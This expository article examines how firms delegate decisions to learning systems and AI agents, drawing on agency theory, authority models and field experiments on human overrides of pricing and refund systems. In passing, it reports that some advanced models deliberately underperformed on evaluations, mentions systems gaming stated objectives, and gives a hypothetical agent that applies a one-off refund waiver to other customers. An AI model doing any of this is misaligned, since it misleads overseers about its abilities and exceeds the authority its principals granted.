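# How firms delegate decisions to learning systems and keep or lose control of them

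## What a firm hands over when it adopts a system that learns

Firms ordinarily get work done by delegating it. An owner who leaves the running of a shop to a manager gives up some control to get more done than one person could alone. Firms now delegate to software too, and increasingly to *learning systems*, whose behaviour comes from training on data and can change after the firm adopts them. Such systems set prices, approve refunds and rank job applicants. An *AI agent* is a learning system that also carries out tasks in other systems, such as editing a customer's record, sending an email or changing the code of a live website. The *deploying firm* puts the system to work, and the *supplier* trains, sells or updates it. One company can be both.

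*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes delegating a task from merely splitting it into parts. Whoever delegates also assigns authority and responsibility, and so has to settle who answers for the outcome. A firm that lets software approve refunds therefore hands over authority as well as clerical work.

### Controlling results and controlling software

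*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then to attain them reliably. This differs from the natural assumption that a firm is in control if its software does as it is told. Under the paper's definition, getting a result by luck, such as winning a lottery, is not control, and neither is getting one that would have happened anyway, such as the sunrise.

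This definition separates the party that sets a goal from whatever it uses to reach it. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that wants parcels to arrive on time and at reasonable cost. The company plans the routes and may pay a bonus for meeting a delivery target, but the drivers steer the trucks and have goals of their own. The company is in control as long as the parcels reliably arrive.

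A firm can control its results without controlling its software, or the other way round. A supermarket may be unable to explain any single forecast from its stock-ordering model and still keep its shelves full, because it counts the gaps on the shelves and can go back to ordering by hand. Another retailer may be losing control of its business even though its pricing system follows every instruction and raises the margin each week, because regular customers are gradually leaving. Whether control has been lost also depends on whose control is meant, and over what. A branch manager can lose all say over shelf prices while head office keeps firm control of profit.

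Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control, and one of them, a working *control loop*, matters from the start. A control loop is a cycle of sensing a result, comparing it with a goal and acting to reduce the difference. A bakery runs one when the staff count the unsold loaves at closing time, find more than the owner wants, and bake fewer the next morning. The loop is broken if nobody counts the loaves or nobody is allowed to change the flour order.

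### What delegation costs, and who really decides

Economists call the party that delegates the *principal* and the party that decides on its behalf the *agent*. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gives the standard account of what this arrangement costs, for the case of company owners and their managers. They reasoned that if both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. They defined *agency cost* as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the *residual loss*, which is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions are not always the best ones for the principal.

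Suppose the owner of a few cafés hires a manager for one of them. The owner pays an accountant to check the receipts, which is monitoring. To win the owner's trust, the manager pays for insurance that would cover any missing cash, which is bonding. The manager still orders a more expensive coffee than the owner would have chosen, and the lost profit is residual loss. Jensen and Meckling also count budget limits and operating rules as monitoring, so a cap on what a refund system may pay out would qualify.

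The owner wants to keep the total cost of delegation low. Jensen and Meckling hold that neither the owner nor the agent can ensure, at no cost, that the agent always decides as the owner would wish. Some residual loss is therefore worth accepting, because a check that costs more than the mistakes it prevents raises the total.

Tomašev and colleagues argue, with qualifications, that a theory about self-interested people applies to software. They write that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but note that some advanced models have deliberately underperformed on evaluations in controlled tests. Even without such a motive, an agent's decisions can diverge from the principal's wishes. Developers may give the system an incomplete objective, or the system may find a way to score well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. The categories of cost therefore still apply,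 but the remedies are harder to transfer, because the bonus that steers a café manager has no direct counterpart for a purchased model, and a learning system has no money to back a guarantee. The closest equivalent to bonding is a safeguard the supplier pays for, such as an outside audit or a promise to cover certain losses.

A principal can also keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the recognised right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. For example, a credit manager may have to sign every loan above a certain size. With three files a day, the manager reads them and sometimes says no. With two hundred, the manager signs whatever the analysts recommend, because overruling them without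 reading the files would probably make the decisions worse. The manager still has formal authority, but the analysts now have real authority. The same thing can happen when a learning system replaces the analysts, even if nobody chose it.

### Why one approval does not settle control

Older business software mostly follows rules that someone wrote. A refund program might pay any claim under $50 that arrives within 30 days of purchase. A manager can read that rule and change it. Until someone does, the program will handle identical claims the same way.

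A learning system has no such rule to read. Its developers train it on, say, several years of past refund decisions, and it picks up patterns that distinguish the claims staff paid from those they refused. The firm finds out how the system behaves mainly by testing it on sample cases, so managers approve the tested version based on its results on those cases. After approval, the system's behaviour can change in at least three ways.

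The firm or the supplier retrains the system on newer data, some of which may come from the system's own earlier decisions. A firm that interviews only the applicants its system ranks highly never learns how the others would have done, so the next round of training has no results for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes this as a loop from data through model and action to new data, and treats the returning data as something the firm has to govern in its own right.

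An update by the supplier can also change how the system decides. A supplier of rule-based software can list the rules it changed, but nobody can list every decision on which a new model will differ from the old one. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of 20 interviewed teams running AI agents for real users relied on closed models from outside suppliers. Teams fit their instructions and tests closely to one model's behavior, so even a more capable new model can break a process that worked. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Dependence on outside suppliers was already growing before AI agents became common. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), financial firms reported that outside parties supplied a third of their AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022.

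Stored memory changes an AI agent's behaviour even when nobody changes the model. Many agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them before the next one. Suppose an employee tells an agent that handles refunds to waive the receipt requirement for one loyal customer. The agent saves the instruction, and the next week it waives the requirement for someone else. Its decisions have changed, although it still runs the trained model that the managers approved. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore list memory as a separate layer from the model and say it needs its own oversight.

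An approval is therefore only one pass through the control loop. Chin and colleagues imagine a heating system whose thermostat measures the room temperature once a year. The room will not stay comfortable, however powerful the heater is. Likewise, a yearly sign-off is too infrequent to control a system that changes every month.

### Levels of delegation

Engineers have for decades graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea equipment. Four levels are enough to describe most of a firm's decisions, and shop prices can illustrate them.

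| Level | What the system does | What people do | With shop prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends | Decide every case | It suggests a price and a manager sets one |
| Decision with review | Decides every case | Check decisions before or soon after they take effect | It reprices overnight and a manager goes through the list before opening |
| Decision within limits | Decides alone inside fixed bounds and refers the rest | Fix the bounds and handle referrals | It moves prices by up to 10 percent and asks about anything larger |
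| Open-ended action | Chooses its own steps towards an objective | Set the objective, watch and step in | Told to clear the winter stock, it cuts prices, emails customers and buys advertising |

The firm chooses a system's level of autonomy, and the system's ability does not determine it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes this point with a five-level scale based on the user's role, from operator, who directs the work, to observer, who can only monitor it. A very capable AI agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from the range of things a system can do. A program that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator is highly autonomous, though its range is very narrow. Moving from decision within limits to open-ended action usually increases both autonomy and range, so it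 is a bigger step than it looks in the table.

These levels describe formal authority. A firm may record a process as "decision with review", but if its reviewers are in the position of the credit manager with two hundred files, the system is deciding alone.

### How far firms have gone

The broadest evidence on AI use comes from a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). In the survey, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was between 50 and 60 percent. Of the firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three functions or fewer, and sales and marketing was the most common function. About 117,000 businesses answered,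 a response rate of roughly 10 percent, so the estimates assume that the firms that did not reply are similar to those that did.

Use has risen slightly since. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it at 19.8 percent for the period ending 3 May 2026, and at around 14 percent in retail. As the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the Census Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function. Part of any increase across that date therefore comes from the new question, which makes longer comparisons unreliable.

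A firm can use AI without delegating decisions to it, however. Two-thirds of the adopters in the Census study used AI only to help people with their tasks, which suggests that these firms were at or near the advice level. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Bonney and colleagues also found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. In those firms, some real authority may already have moved to a system that no manager approved.

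Figures on how much firms delegate to AI are scarcer and come from narrower samples. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 55 percent of AI uses in finance involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. Pan and colleagues, who surveyed the builders of 86 deployed AI agents in 2025, found that 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. They recruited respondents largely through their own professional networks, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

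Large firms have expanded their use of AI agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey, reports that 40 percent of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. Firms' willingness to let agents act without human approval has not grown to match. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a VentureBeat survey of firms that deploy autonomous AI agents. The share that let automated tests alone clear some changes to live software, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August, though the drop may partly reflect who happened to answer. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия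 человека*, a Russian trade-press account of a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, also gives a low figure, with 10 percent of organisations letting AI agents decide across several business functions without a person's approval.

### The refund desk

The costs of delegation are easier to compare with numbers attached. The retailer described here is invented, and so are all its figures.

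An online retailer receives 20,000 refund requests a month, with an average claim of $60. It has bought a learning system that can decide each request. The system gets 2 percent of them wrong, either paying a claim that the retailer's policy excludes or refusing one that it covers. The retailer can also employ reviewers, who each check 20 requests an hour, cost $30 an hour, and catch 70 percent of the errors in the requests they check.

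The retailer is the principal and the system is the agent. Reviewers' wages are a monitoring cost, and the errors they miss are part of the residual loss. The retailer could run the desk at any of the four levels, from a system that only advises its clerks to an AI agent that corresponds with customers and settles claims at its own discretion. The starting figures simplify by treating the error rate as fixed, although an update could change it overnight, and by assuming that a reviewer is as alert on the last request of the day as on the first.

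## Deciding whether a person or the system has the final say

When a person and a learning system both look at a case, they will sometimes disagree, so the firm has to settle beforehand whose decision stands. That choice affects how good the person's judgement will be, because people work harder on decisions they expect to count. The firm therefore needs to consider more than which of the two is right more often. Economists studied this problem with bosses and subordinates long before anyone applied it to software.

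### What a boss gains by letting go

Aghion and Tirole based their account of formal and real authority on a model of who finds things out. Suppose an online retailer features one product on its front page each week. A merchandiser proposes the product and a boss approves it. At the start, all the candidates look alike to both. One product would earn the most profit. Another would suit the merchandiser best, perhaps because the brand is pleasant to work with, and would still earn the firm something. At least one would be a disaster. Both people can do research, and the more effort either puts in, the better that person's chance of learning how every product would turn out.

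If the boss's research succeeds, the boss picks the most profitable product, whatever the merchandiser proposed. If it fails, the boss approves the merchandiser's proposal, because that is better than featuring nothing, and featuring nothing is better than picking at random and risking the disaster. The credit manager with two hundred files signs for the same reason. This reasoning assumes that the merchandiser would never favour a product that loses the firm money. Aghion and Tirole point out that where this could happen, an uninformed boss can still use formal authority by withholding approval until the merchandiser produces evidence that rules out the harmful products.

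The merchandiser gains nothing from research when the boss has also found the answer and overrules the proposal, so the more closely the boss looks into the products, the less research the merchandiser does. If the boss gives up the right to overrule, the merchandiser does more research, but the boss loses control over the choice. When both know the answer, the firm now gets the merchandiser's favourite instead of the most profitable product. The boss also has less reason to do research, and so knows less.

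Aghion and Tirole conclude that bosses should keep the decisions they already understand well, since a subordinate's initiative adds little there. Decisions that matter little to the firm but a great deal to the subordinate are good ones to hand over. Under contingent delegation, a middle course they also describe, a merchandiser, for example, can go ahead with a product without approval. The boss can pull it afterwards at some cost, so the boss does this only when the loss from leaving it up is large.

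The trade-off applies where somebody has to discover the right answer. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer checking improves behaviour. Most refund claims are more like monitoring, because a written policy settles which claims qualify.

Staff also have to believe that the boss will let their decisions stand. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, start from the fact that a boss inside a firm can always overrule a subordinate. The subordinate's authority therefore depends on the boss's promise not to, which the boss will keep only while a good working relationship is worth more than getting their way in the current disagreement. A firm that tells its staff they may overrule the software is making the same kind of promise. If managers regularly restore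 the system's choice afterwards, staff have little reason to keep looking for better ones.

### A system in the boss's place

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) replaces the boss's research with a system. With probability E, the system learns how every product would do and then chooses the best one for the firm. It costs nothing to run, and everybody knows its reliability, E. The merchandiser still chooses how much effort, e, to put in, and e is also the probability that the effort succeeds.

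The firm earns B if its best product goes on the front page, and a share α of B if the merchandiser's favourite goes there instead. The merchandiser gets a personal benefit b if the favourite is chosen, but only a share β of b if the firm's best product is. When α is high, the firm loses little by letting the merchandiser choose.

If the system has the final say, the firm gets B whenever the system finds the answer. Otherwise, the firm adopts the merchandiser's proposal, if there is one. If the merchandiser has the final say, the firm gets αB whenever the merchandiser knows the answer. Otherwise, the merchandiser accepts whatever the system has found.

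| | System has the final say | Merchandiser has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's payoff | EB + (1 − E)eαB | eαB + (1 − e)EB |
| Merchandiser's gain per unit of extra effort | (1 − E)b | (1 − βE)b |

The second row determines how hard the merchandiser works. When the system has the final say, the merchandiser's research is useful only if the system fails, which happens with probability 1 − E. When the merchandiser has the final say, research is always useful, but it replaces a benefit of βb that the merchandiser would have received anyway with probability E. Since β is at most 1, the merchandiser works at least as hard with the final say as without it. In both cases, the merchandiser works less as the system gets better, which Athey and colleagues call falling "asleep at the wheel".

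To see how much this can matter, let B and b both equal 1, let α be 0.8 and β be 0.5, and let effort cost the merchandiser e²/2. The marginal cost of effort is then e, so the merchandiser chooses e = 1 − E under system authority and e = 1 − 0.5E under their own. Substituting these into the first row gives the firm E + 0.8(1 − E)² if the system decides and 0.8(1 − 0.5E) + 0.5E² if the merchandiser does.

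| Reliability E | Effort if the system decides | Effort if the merchandiser decides | Firm's payoff if the system decides | Firm's payoff if the merchandiser decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.692 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.728 | 0.740 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.908 | 0.845 |

The two payoffs are equal when 0.3E² = 0.2E, which gives E = 0.67. Below that the merchandiser should have the final say, and above it the system should. (The simplified condition printed in the working paper has the ratio of the two efforts upside down, and would hand authority to the system at every level of reliability in this example.)

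The table also shows, less expectedly, that the firm earns 0.8 with no system but less with a system of reliability 0.3 or 0.6, even if it gives the final say to the right party. Its best available payoff falls to 0.72 at E = 0.4 and returns to 0.8 only when E reaches 0.75. Below that level, the merchandiser cuts back on research by more than the system's discoveries make up for.

Firms whose staff already do thorough work have the most to lose from a mediocre system. In the worked case, a merchandiser without a system works hard enough to always find the answer. If the cost of effort doubles, they find it only half the time, and the firm earns 0.40 with no system. Any improvement in the system then raises the firm's payoff, for instance to 0.51 at E = 0.3. The point at which authority should change hands stays at 0.67.

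### Four kinds of system

Athey and colleagues combine the choice of who decides with a second question: whether the firm would want the system to be any better.

| Kind of system | Who has the final say | Does the firm want a better one? | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | System | Yes | The system is close to perfect |
| Augmentation | Employee | Yes | The system is weak, the employee largely shares the firm's aims, and effort hardly reacts to the system |
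| Unreliable | System | No | The system is fairly strong and the employee's aims differ, but the firm still needs the employee's effort, which reacts strongly |
| Antagonistic | Employee | No | The system is weak, aims are close, and effort reacts strongly |

The firm deliberately chooses an "unreliable" system over a better one so that the employee stays alert for the cases the system misses. The firm lets an "antagonistic" system recommend options that the employee particularly dislikes, so that the employee does the research to avoid those options.

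Few managers would buy a weaker system to keep their staff attentive, and Athey and colleagues' model overstates the case for doing so because it rules out other remedies. It fixes pay, so the firm cannot reward accuracy, and it assumes staff know how good the system is. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled workers who can misjudge the system and who spend the time it saves them on further projects. If the workers judge it correctly, a better system always raises their joint output. If they overrate it, they withdraw too much effort, and a better system can lower output. Telling staff accurately how often the system is wrong may therefore achieve some of what a deliberately weaker system achieves in Athey and colleagues' model.

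### Do people stop looking?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the effort effect on 181 professional recruiters, whom he paid their usual hourly rates plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no system or with one that was right about 75 percent of the time, about 85 percent of the time, or always. He told those with a system how accurate it was and let them practise with it, but the recruiters always made the final decision.

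| System | Its own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is well known for finding that recruiters did better with the weaker system. The one-point difference in how often they made the right decision is well within chance (p = 0.52). On Dell'Acqua's ten-point score, which takes the recruiters' confidence into account, those using the weaker system scored 7.37 and those using the stronger one 7.16, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

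The difference in time is much better supported, but it does not fit the model neatly. Athey and colleagues' equations imply that people work hardest with no system at all. Recruiters without one spent about as long on each application as those with the stronger system, so the weaker system seems to have increased effort, whereas in the model the stronger one reduces it. Perhaps advice that is often wrong gives people more to think about. Recruiters with the weaker system spent longer on each application but did not open significantly more of its sections.

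Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same figures that the firm would have gained most on this task by leaving the recruiters out. The stronger system would have scored 85 percent alone, and the recruiters who used it scored 74. He also notes that one group read that its system performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other read that its system performed "well" and made "some". The wording may have caused part of the effect, and he doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. Even the recruiters with the perfect predictor, who had read that it was almost never wrong, followed it only about 85 percent of the time. More experienced recruiters gained less from it than novices did.

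No one seems to have published a direct repetition of the experiment. In the closest later test, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025) paid members of the public to judge whether statements were true. The participants could search the web, and for some statements they also saw OpenAI's GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. Seeing the estimate reduced their effort by roughly a tenth but raised their accuracy from 68.9 to 72.3 percent, so hiding it to keep people working would have been a mistake.

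The participants' larger mistake was trusting themselves too much. They would have done better to follow the system when its confidence was high, but they clearly outperformed it when its confidence was low. Agarwal and colleagues therefore had people decide the cases where the system's probability fell between 33 and 69 percent, and let the system decide the rest alone. Accuracy rose to 74.9 percent, compared with 73.3 percent when the system decided every case. Whether people saw the system's estimate on the cases left to them made almost no difference.

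Dividing the final say between people and the system is better than giving one party the final say on everything, but the best division goes out of date quickly. Agarwal and colleagues recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The new division still sent some statements to people, though far fewer, and was only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the system. The participants were amateurs, and professionals who know things the system doesn't might add more.

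### What the model leaves out

In Athey and colleagues' basic model, the worst outcome is that nobody finds the answer and the firm earns nothing. When a real system fails to find the answer, it often gives a wrong one, and an occasional wrong answer may cost far more than a good one earns. In the worked case with E = 0.9, the firm's expected payoff is 0.908 if the system decides and 0.845 if the merchandiser does. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the system picks a product that loses 12 times what the best product earns. If the system decides, the firm bears the whole expected loss of 0.12. If the merchandiser decides, and works as hard as before, the bad choice gets through only the 45 percent of the time when the merchandiser knows nothing. The payoffs become about 0.788 and 0.791, so the merchandiser should have the final say. A short trial may miss an error that occurs once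 in a hundred cases.

The model also assumes that the firm and its staff know E from the start. In practice they have to learn it, and the arrangement they choose affects what they can learn. Qi and Wang describe work by De Véricourt and Gurkan, who show that people supervising a machine may never discover whether it is better than they are, because they check it selectively and rarely try doing without their own judgement. The firm has no results for the choices nobody tried, just as it has none for applicants it never interviewed. The next update can also change a system's reliability, which may move the system across the handover point without anyone noticing.

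Finally, the basic model assumes that the system pursues the firm's objective. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that firms cannot take this for granted, since training does not guarantee that an AI agent pursues even the objective its developers intended. Athey and colleagues allow for a biased system in an extension. Suppose, in the worked case, that the system reliably finds its preferred choices, but they are worth only 0.8 to the firm, the same as the merchandiser's. Giving the system authority then earns the firm 0.8E + 0.8(1 − E)², which never exceeds the 0.8 it earns with no system, so the firm has no reason to hand over the decision.

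### Counting the errors that a last look adds

Many decisions pass through several people or systems, and each check can introduce an error as well as correct one. In *Optimal Integration*, Zhong worked out that the final say should go to the decision-maker with the highest ratio of the probability of correcting an error to the probability of introducing one. Hadfield and Koh explain that the rule covers decisions between two options where a right answer exists and mistakes come from execution. It therefore suits approving refunds much better than choosing stories for a front page.

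If a share x of decisions is wrong before a check, and the checker corrects a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share n of the right ones, the share wrong afterwards is n + x(1 − c − n). Applying this formula to two checkers, A and B, in both orders shows that putting B last leaves fewer errors exactly when c/n is higher for B than for A. The share of errors at the start does not affect which order is better.

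At the refund desk, the system decides each request without regard to any earlier decision and gets 2 percent wrong. It therefore corrects 98 percent of earlier errors and spoils 2 percent of earlier correct decisions, a ratio of 49. The reviewers correct 70 percent of the errors they see. If they also wrongly reverse 1 percent of the correct decisions, their ratio is 70, which is higher than the system's, so they should have the final say. They would then fix 280 of the system's 400 monthly errors and add 196 new ones, leaving 316.

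If they wrongly reverse 2 percent of the correct decisions, their ratio drops to 35. They then add 392 errors while correcting the same 280, and the desk ends up with 512 errors, more than if nobody had checked. Review breaks even when they wrongly reverse one in every 70 correct decisions. A firm that counts only the errors its reviewers catch cannot tell whether review reduces or increases its total errors.

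Zhong also found that adding few new errors matters most at the last step, so the party with the final say need not be the one that removes the most errors. A reviewer who spots many problems but is quick to change things may be more useful early on, with a more cautious checker afterwards.

### An employee who knows more and leans the other way

An employee may have information that the system lacks, but may also want a different outcome from the firm. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, gives an exact condition for when to let such an employee decide. Suppose the system estimates the probability that a refund claim is fraudulent. The retailer would refuse any claim above 50 percent, but the clerk, who has to deal with angry customers, refuses only those above 70 percent. They disagree about claims between 50 and 70 percent.

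Suppose the system puts a claim at 60 percent, and the clerk then reads the customer's emails. If the emails would move the estimate to either 40 or 80 percent, the clerk should decide, because the clerk would pay at 40 and refuse at 80, as the retailer would. If the emails could only move the estimate to 55 or 65, the retailer should act on the system's estimate, because the clerk would pay in both cases and the retailer would refuse. For the clerk to have the final say, the clerk's knowledge has to be strong enough to move the estimate past either end of the range in which the two disagree.

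A little extra knowledge can make the clerk's authority more harmful. When the estimate is 80 percent, a clerk who learns nothing further refuses the claim, as the retailer wishes. A clerk whose reading moves the estimate to 65 or 95 percent will pay some claims that the retailer would have refused. Xu therefore finds that requiring a person to decide every case makes some decisions worse than full automation would.

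The retailer could instead ask the clerk what the emails contain and make the decision itself. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, analysed that choice for human managers. An employee who wants a different outcome will slant the report, so the firm often does better by handing over the decision, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the firm's uncertainty. The experimental evidence suggests that asking would gain little anyway. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal rule combining the participants' estimates with the system's would be 75.3 percent accurate, barely above the 74.9 percent from dividing the cases.

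Xu also shows that a retailer can sometimes do better by giving a biased employee a less informative prediction. Suppose a fraud warning gives a clerk who has also found something suspicious more than enough reason to refuse a claim. The retailer can then lower the threshold for warnings until they give such a clerk only just enough reason. The clerk acts on each warning as before, but more claims carry one, so the clerk refuses some fraudulent claims that would otherwise have gone through. This does not deceive the clerk, who in the model knows how the system issues its warnings. However, the retailer has to know the clerk's bias and information precisely. Few firms do, so giving employees accurate information is the safer starting point.

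### Which question to ask first

The order of the questions matters, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **What is the worst that one wrong decision could do, and could the firm undo it?** Comparisons of average accuracy do not answer this. A mistaken $60 refund is cheap and easy to correct, so the refund desk can go on to the next question. If the same system could also close customers' accounts, the retailer would need to settle the final say on closures separately.
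2. **Does a policy already fix the right answer, or does somebody have to find it?** For refunds the policy mostly does, so the retailer can compare error rates. For the front page it does not, and the retailer has to ask how much research the merchandiser will still do once the system arrives.
3. **How many errors remain under each arrangement?** The retailer should run the same past claims through the system alone, the reviewers alone and the two together, and count the correct decisions that reviewers spoil. Field evidence on overrides can suggest what to expect, but the one-in-70 line comes from this desk's own figures.
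4. **Does the system know when it is unsure?** If claims it marks as doubtful really do go wrong more often, the retailer can leave the clear ones to the system and the doubtful ones to people.
5. **On the doubtful claims, what do the reviewers know that the system does not, and would the retailer agree with how they use it?** Reviewers who can read the customer's emails may deserve the final say. If they see only what the system sees, and it still makes fewer errors, they do not.

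## Deciding whether staff may override the system

A firm that leaves a decision to a learning system can still let its staff override it, which means they replace the system's decision in a particular case with their own. At a retailer's refund desk, for example, the system might settle every claim by default, while a clerk who disagrees with a result can reverse it. Most decisions then go through unchanged, and whether the retailer gains or loses from the overrides depends on how well the clerks choose which decisions to reverse.

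### The case for and the case against

Staff may know things that the system has no data on, such as a supplier's remark that a product is about to sell out. They may also handle cases unlike any in the training data better than the system does, and they can stop obvious errors. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes two such errors in pricing. In one, programs that tracked competitors' prices raised a textbook's price to $23 million. In the other, an automatic pricing error put thousands of products on sale for a penny, and many small vendors lost up to £100,000.

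However, staff have their own habits, biases and interests. A clerk may pay a doubtful claim to avoid an argument. People are also inconsistent. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer) describes a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer, built from that person's past prices. During a sale, salespeople saw their own model's price and could adjust their quote. The recommendations raised profit. Since each model only reapplied the salesperson's own policy, the gain probably came from applying it more consistently.

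### What happened when retailers blocked overrides

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested overrides at an American car parts retailer. The system flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, and the retailer's buyers vetoed more than half of the removals. For 12 months, across more than 30,000 products, the researchers let the vetoes stand in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The vetoes reduced profit by 5.77 percent.

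Vetoes did raise profit on new products, by more than 23 percent, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), an account from Kushwaha's own university, George Mason. The system relied on sales histories, which new parts lack. Buyers could ask the manufacturers, who see early demand because they supply car dealers while the cars are under warranty. Vetoes lost money on older parts, which made up most of the range. The retailer could therefore have kept the veto for new parts and withdrawn it for the rest, and it would have needed only launch dates to tell them apart.

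*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock. Profit was 4.92 percent higher than with no human intervention. Correcting an input may be safer than overruling an output, but the comparison does not prove this because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

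Most of the gain from the merchants' changes came from high-margin products. In a web appendix covering 17,476 products and 24 merchants, Kesavan and colleagues rank the products by the gross margin they had earned the year before. The top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain and the top fifth for 97 percent. Between the 20th and 40th percentiles, the merchants' changes reduced profit. Yet the merchants changed about four in five forecasts for established products, whether the margin was high or low. By the appendix's figures, limiting changes to the top three-tenths of products would have increased the total gain by about 7 percent and saved most of the work.

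The appendix also derives when a person's adjustment makes a forecast more accurate. Let ε be the error in the system's forecast and η the merchant's adjustment. Leaving aside any constant bias, the adjusted forecast has error variance

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The adjustment helps only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η), which means the merchant's changes must correct the system's errors enough to outweigh the noise they add. In the experiment, the adjustments added 2,361 units of variance and removed 4,130. A merchant with inside knowledge but erratic judgement could still make the forecast worse.

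At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets prices by default, and category managers can cut them further but cannot raise them. These overrides affected about 7 percent of daily prices and 15 percent of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024), three of whose authors worked at Zalando, reports two experiments in which the company blocked overrides on randomly chosen groups of products. For each override, the researchers had a forecast of how the profit margin would differ between the algorithm's price and the manager's. To limit the business risk, the pilot covered only the half of overrides that ranked worst by this forecast.

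| | Pilot | Full-range experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Overrides blocked | Only those in the worst-ranked half | All |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Effect on prices* | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on revenue* | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on profit* | +237% | −13%, within chance |

*On products whose prices managers had tried to override.

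In the full-range experiment, blocking the better-ranked half of overrides reduced profit on the affected products by 32 percent. Blocking the worse-ranked half raised profit on its products by about 10 percent, a change that could be due to chance. So Zalando's managers were making some very good decisions along with the bad ones, and the forecast could help tell them apart.

The pilot's 237 percent needs some caution because part of its sample would have made a loss at the managers' prices, so the percentage starts from a small base. The worse half in the full-range experiment contained the same kind of override as the pilot, yet blocking it gained far less. Both experiments were also short. A coat left unsold at the algorithm's higher price may need a deeper discount later, which would not be visible within two weeks.

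Some of the damage occurred because managers who overrode the algorithm always chose the same discount for every country, while the algorithm priced each country separately. A manager who correctly saw that a boot was going out of fashion in Spain would also cut its price in Sweden. Letting managers override one country at a time might use their knowledge of fashion and avoid some of the loss.

### Managers who ignore recommendations

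At Zara, by contrast, a system recommended clearance prices and managers set them. In a 2008 pilot the system raised revenue by almost 6 percent, but after the full launch in 2010 managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied the records of seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

The managers had long priced by a rule of thumb based on how quickly stock would run out, and many kept to it. In countries where Zara owned the shops, managers were 2.3 percent more likely to depart from the recommendation for each extra week needed to clear the stock, and 6.8 percent more likely for each extra price they had to set. Franchise managers, by contrast, tended to follow the system slightly more when they had more prices to set. If managers override the system more often when they are busier, the cause is probably habit, because being busy does not give them better information.

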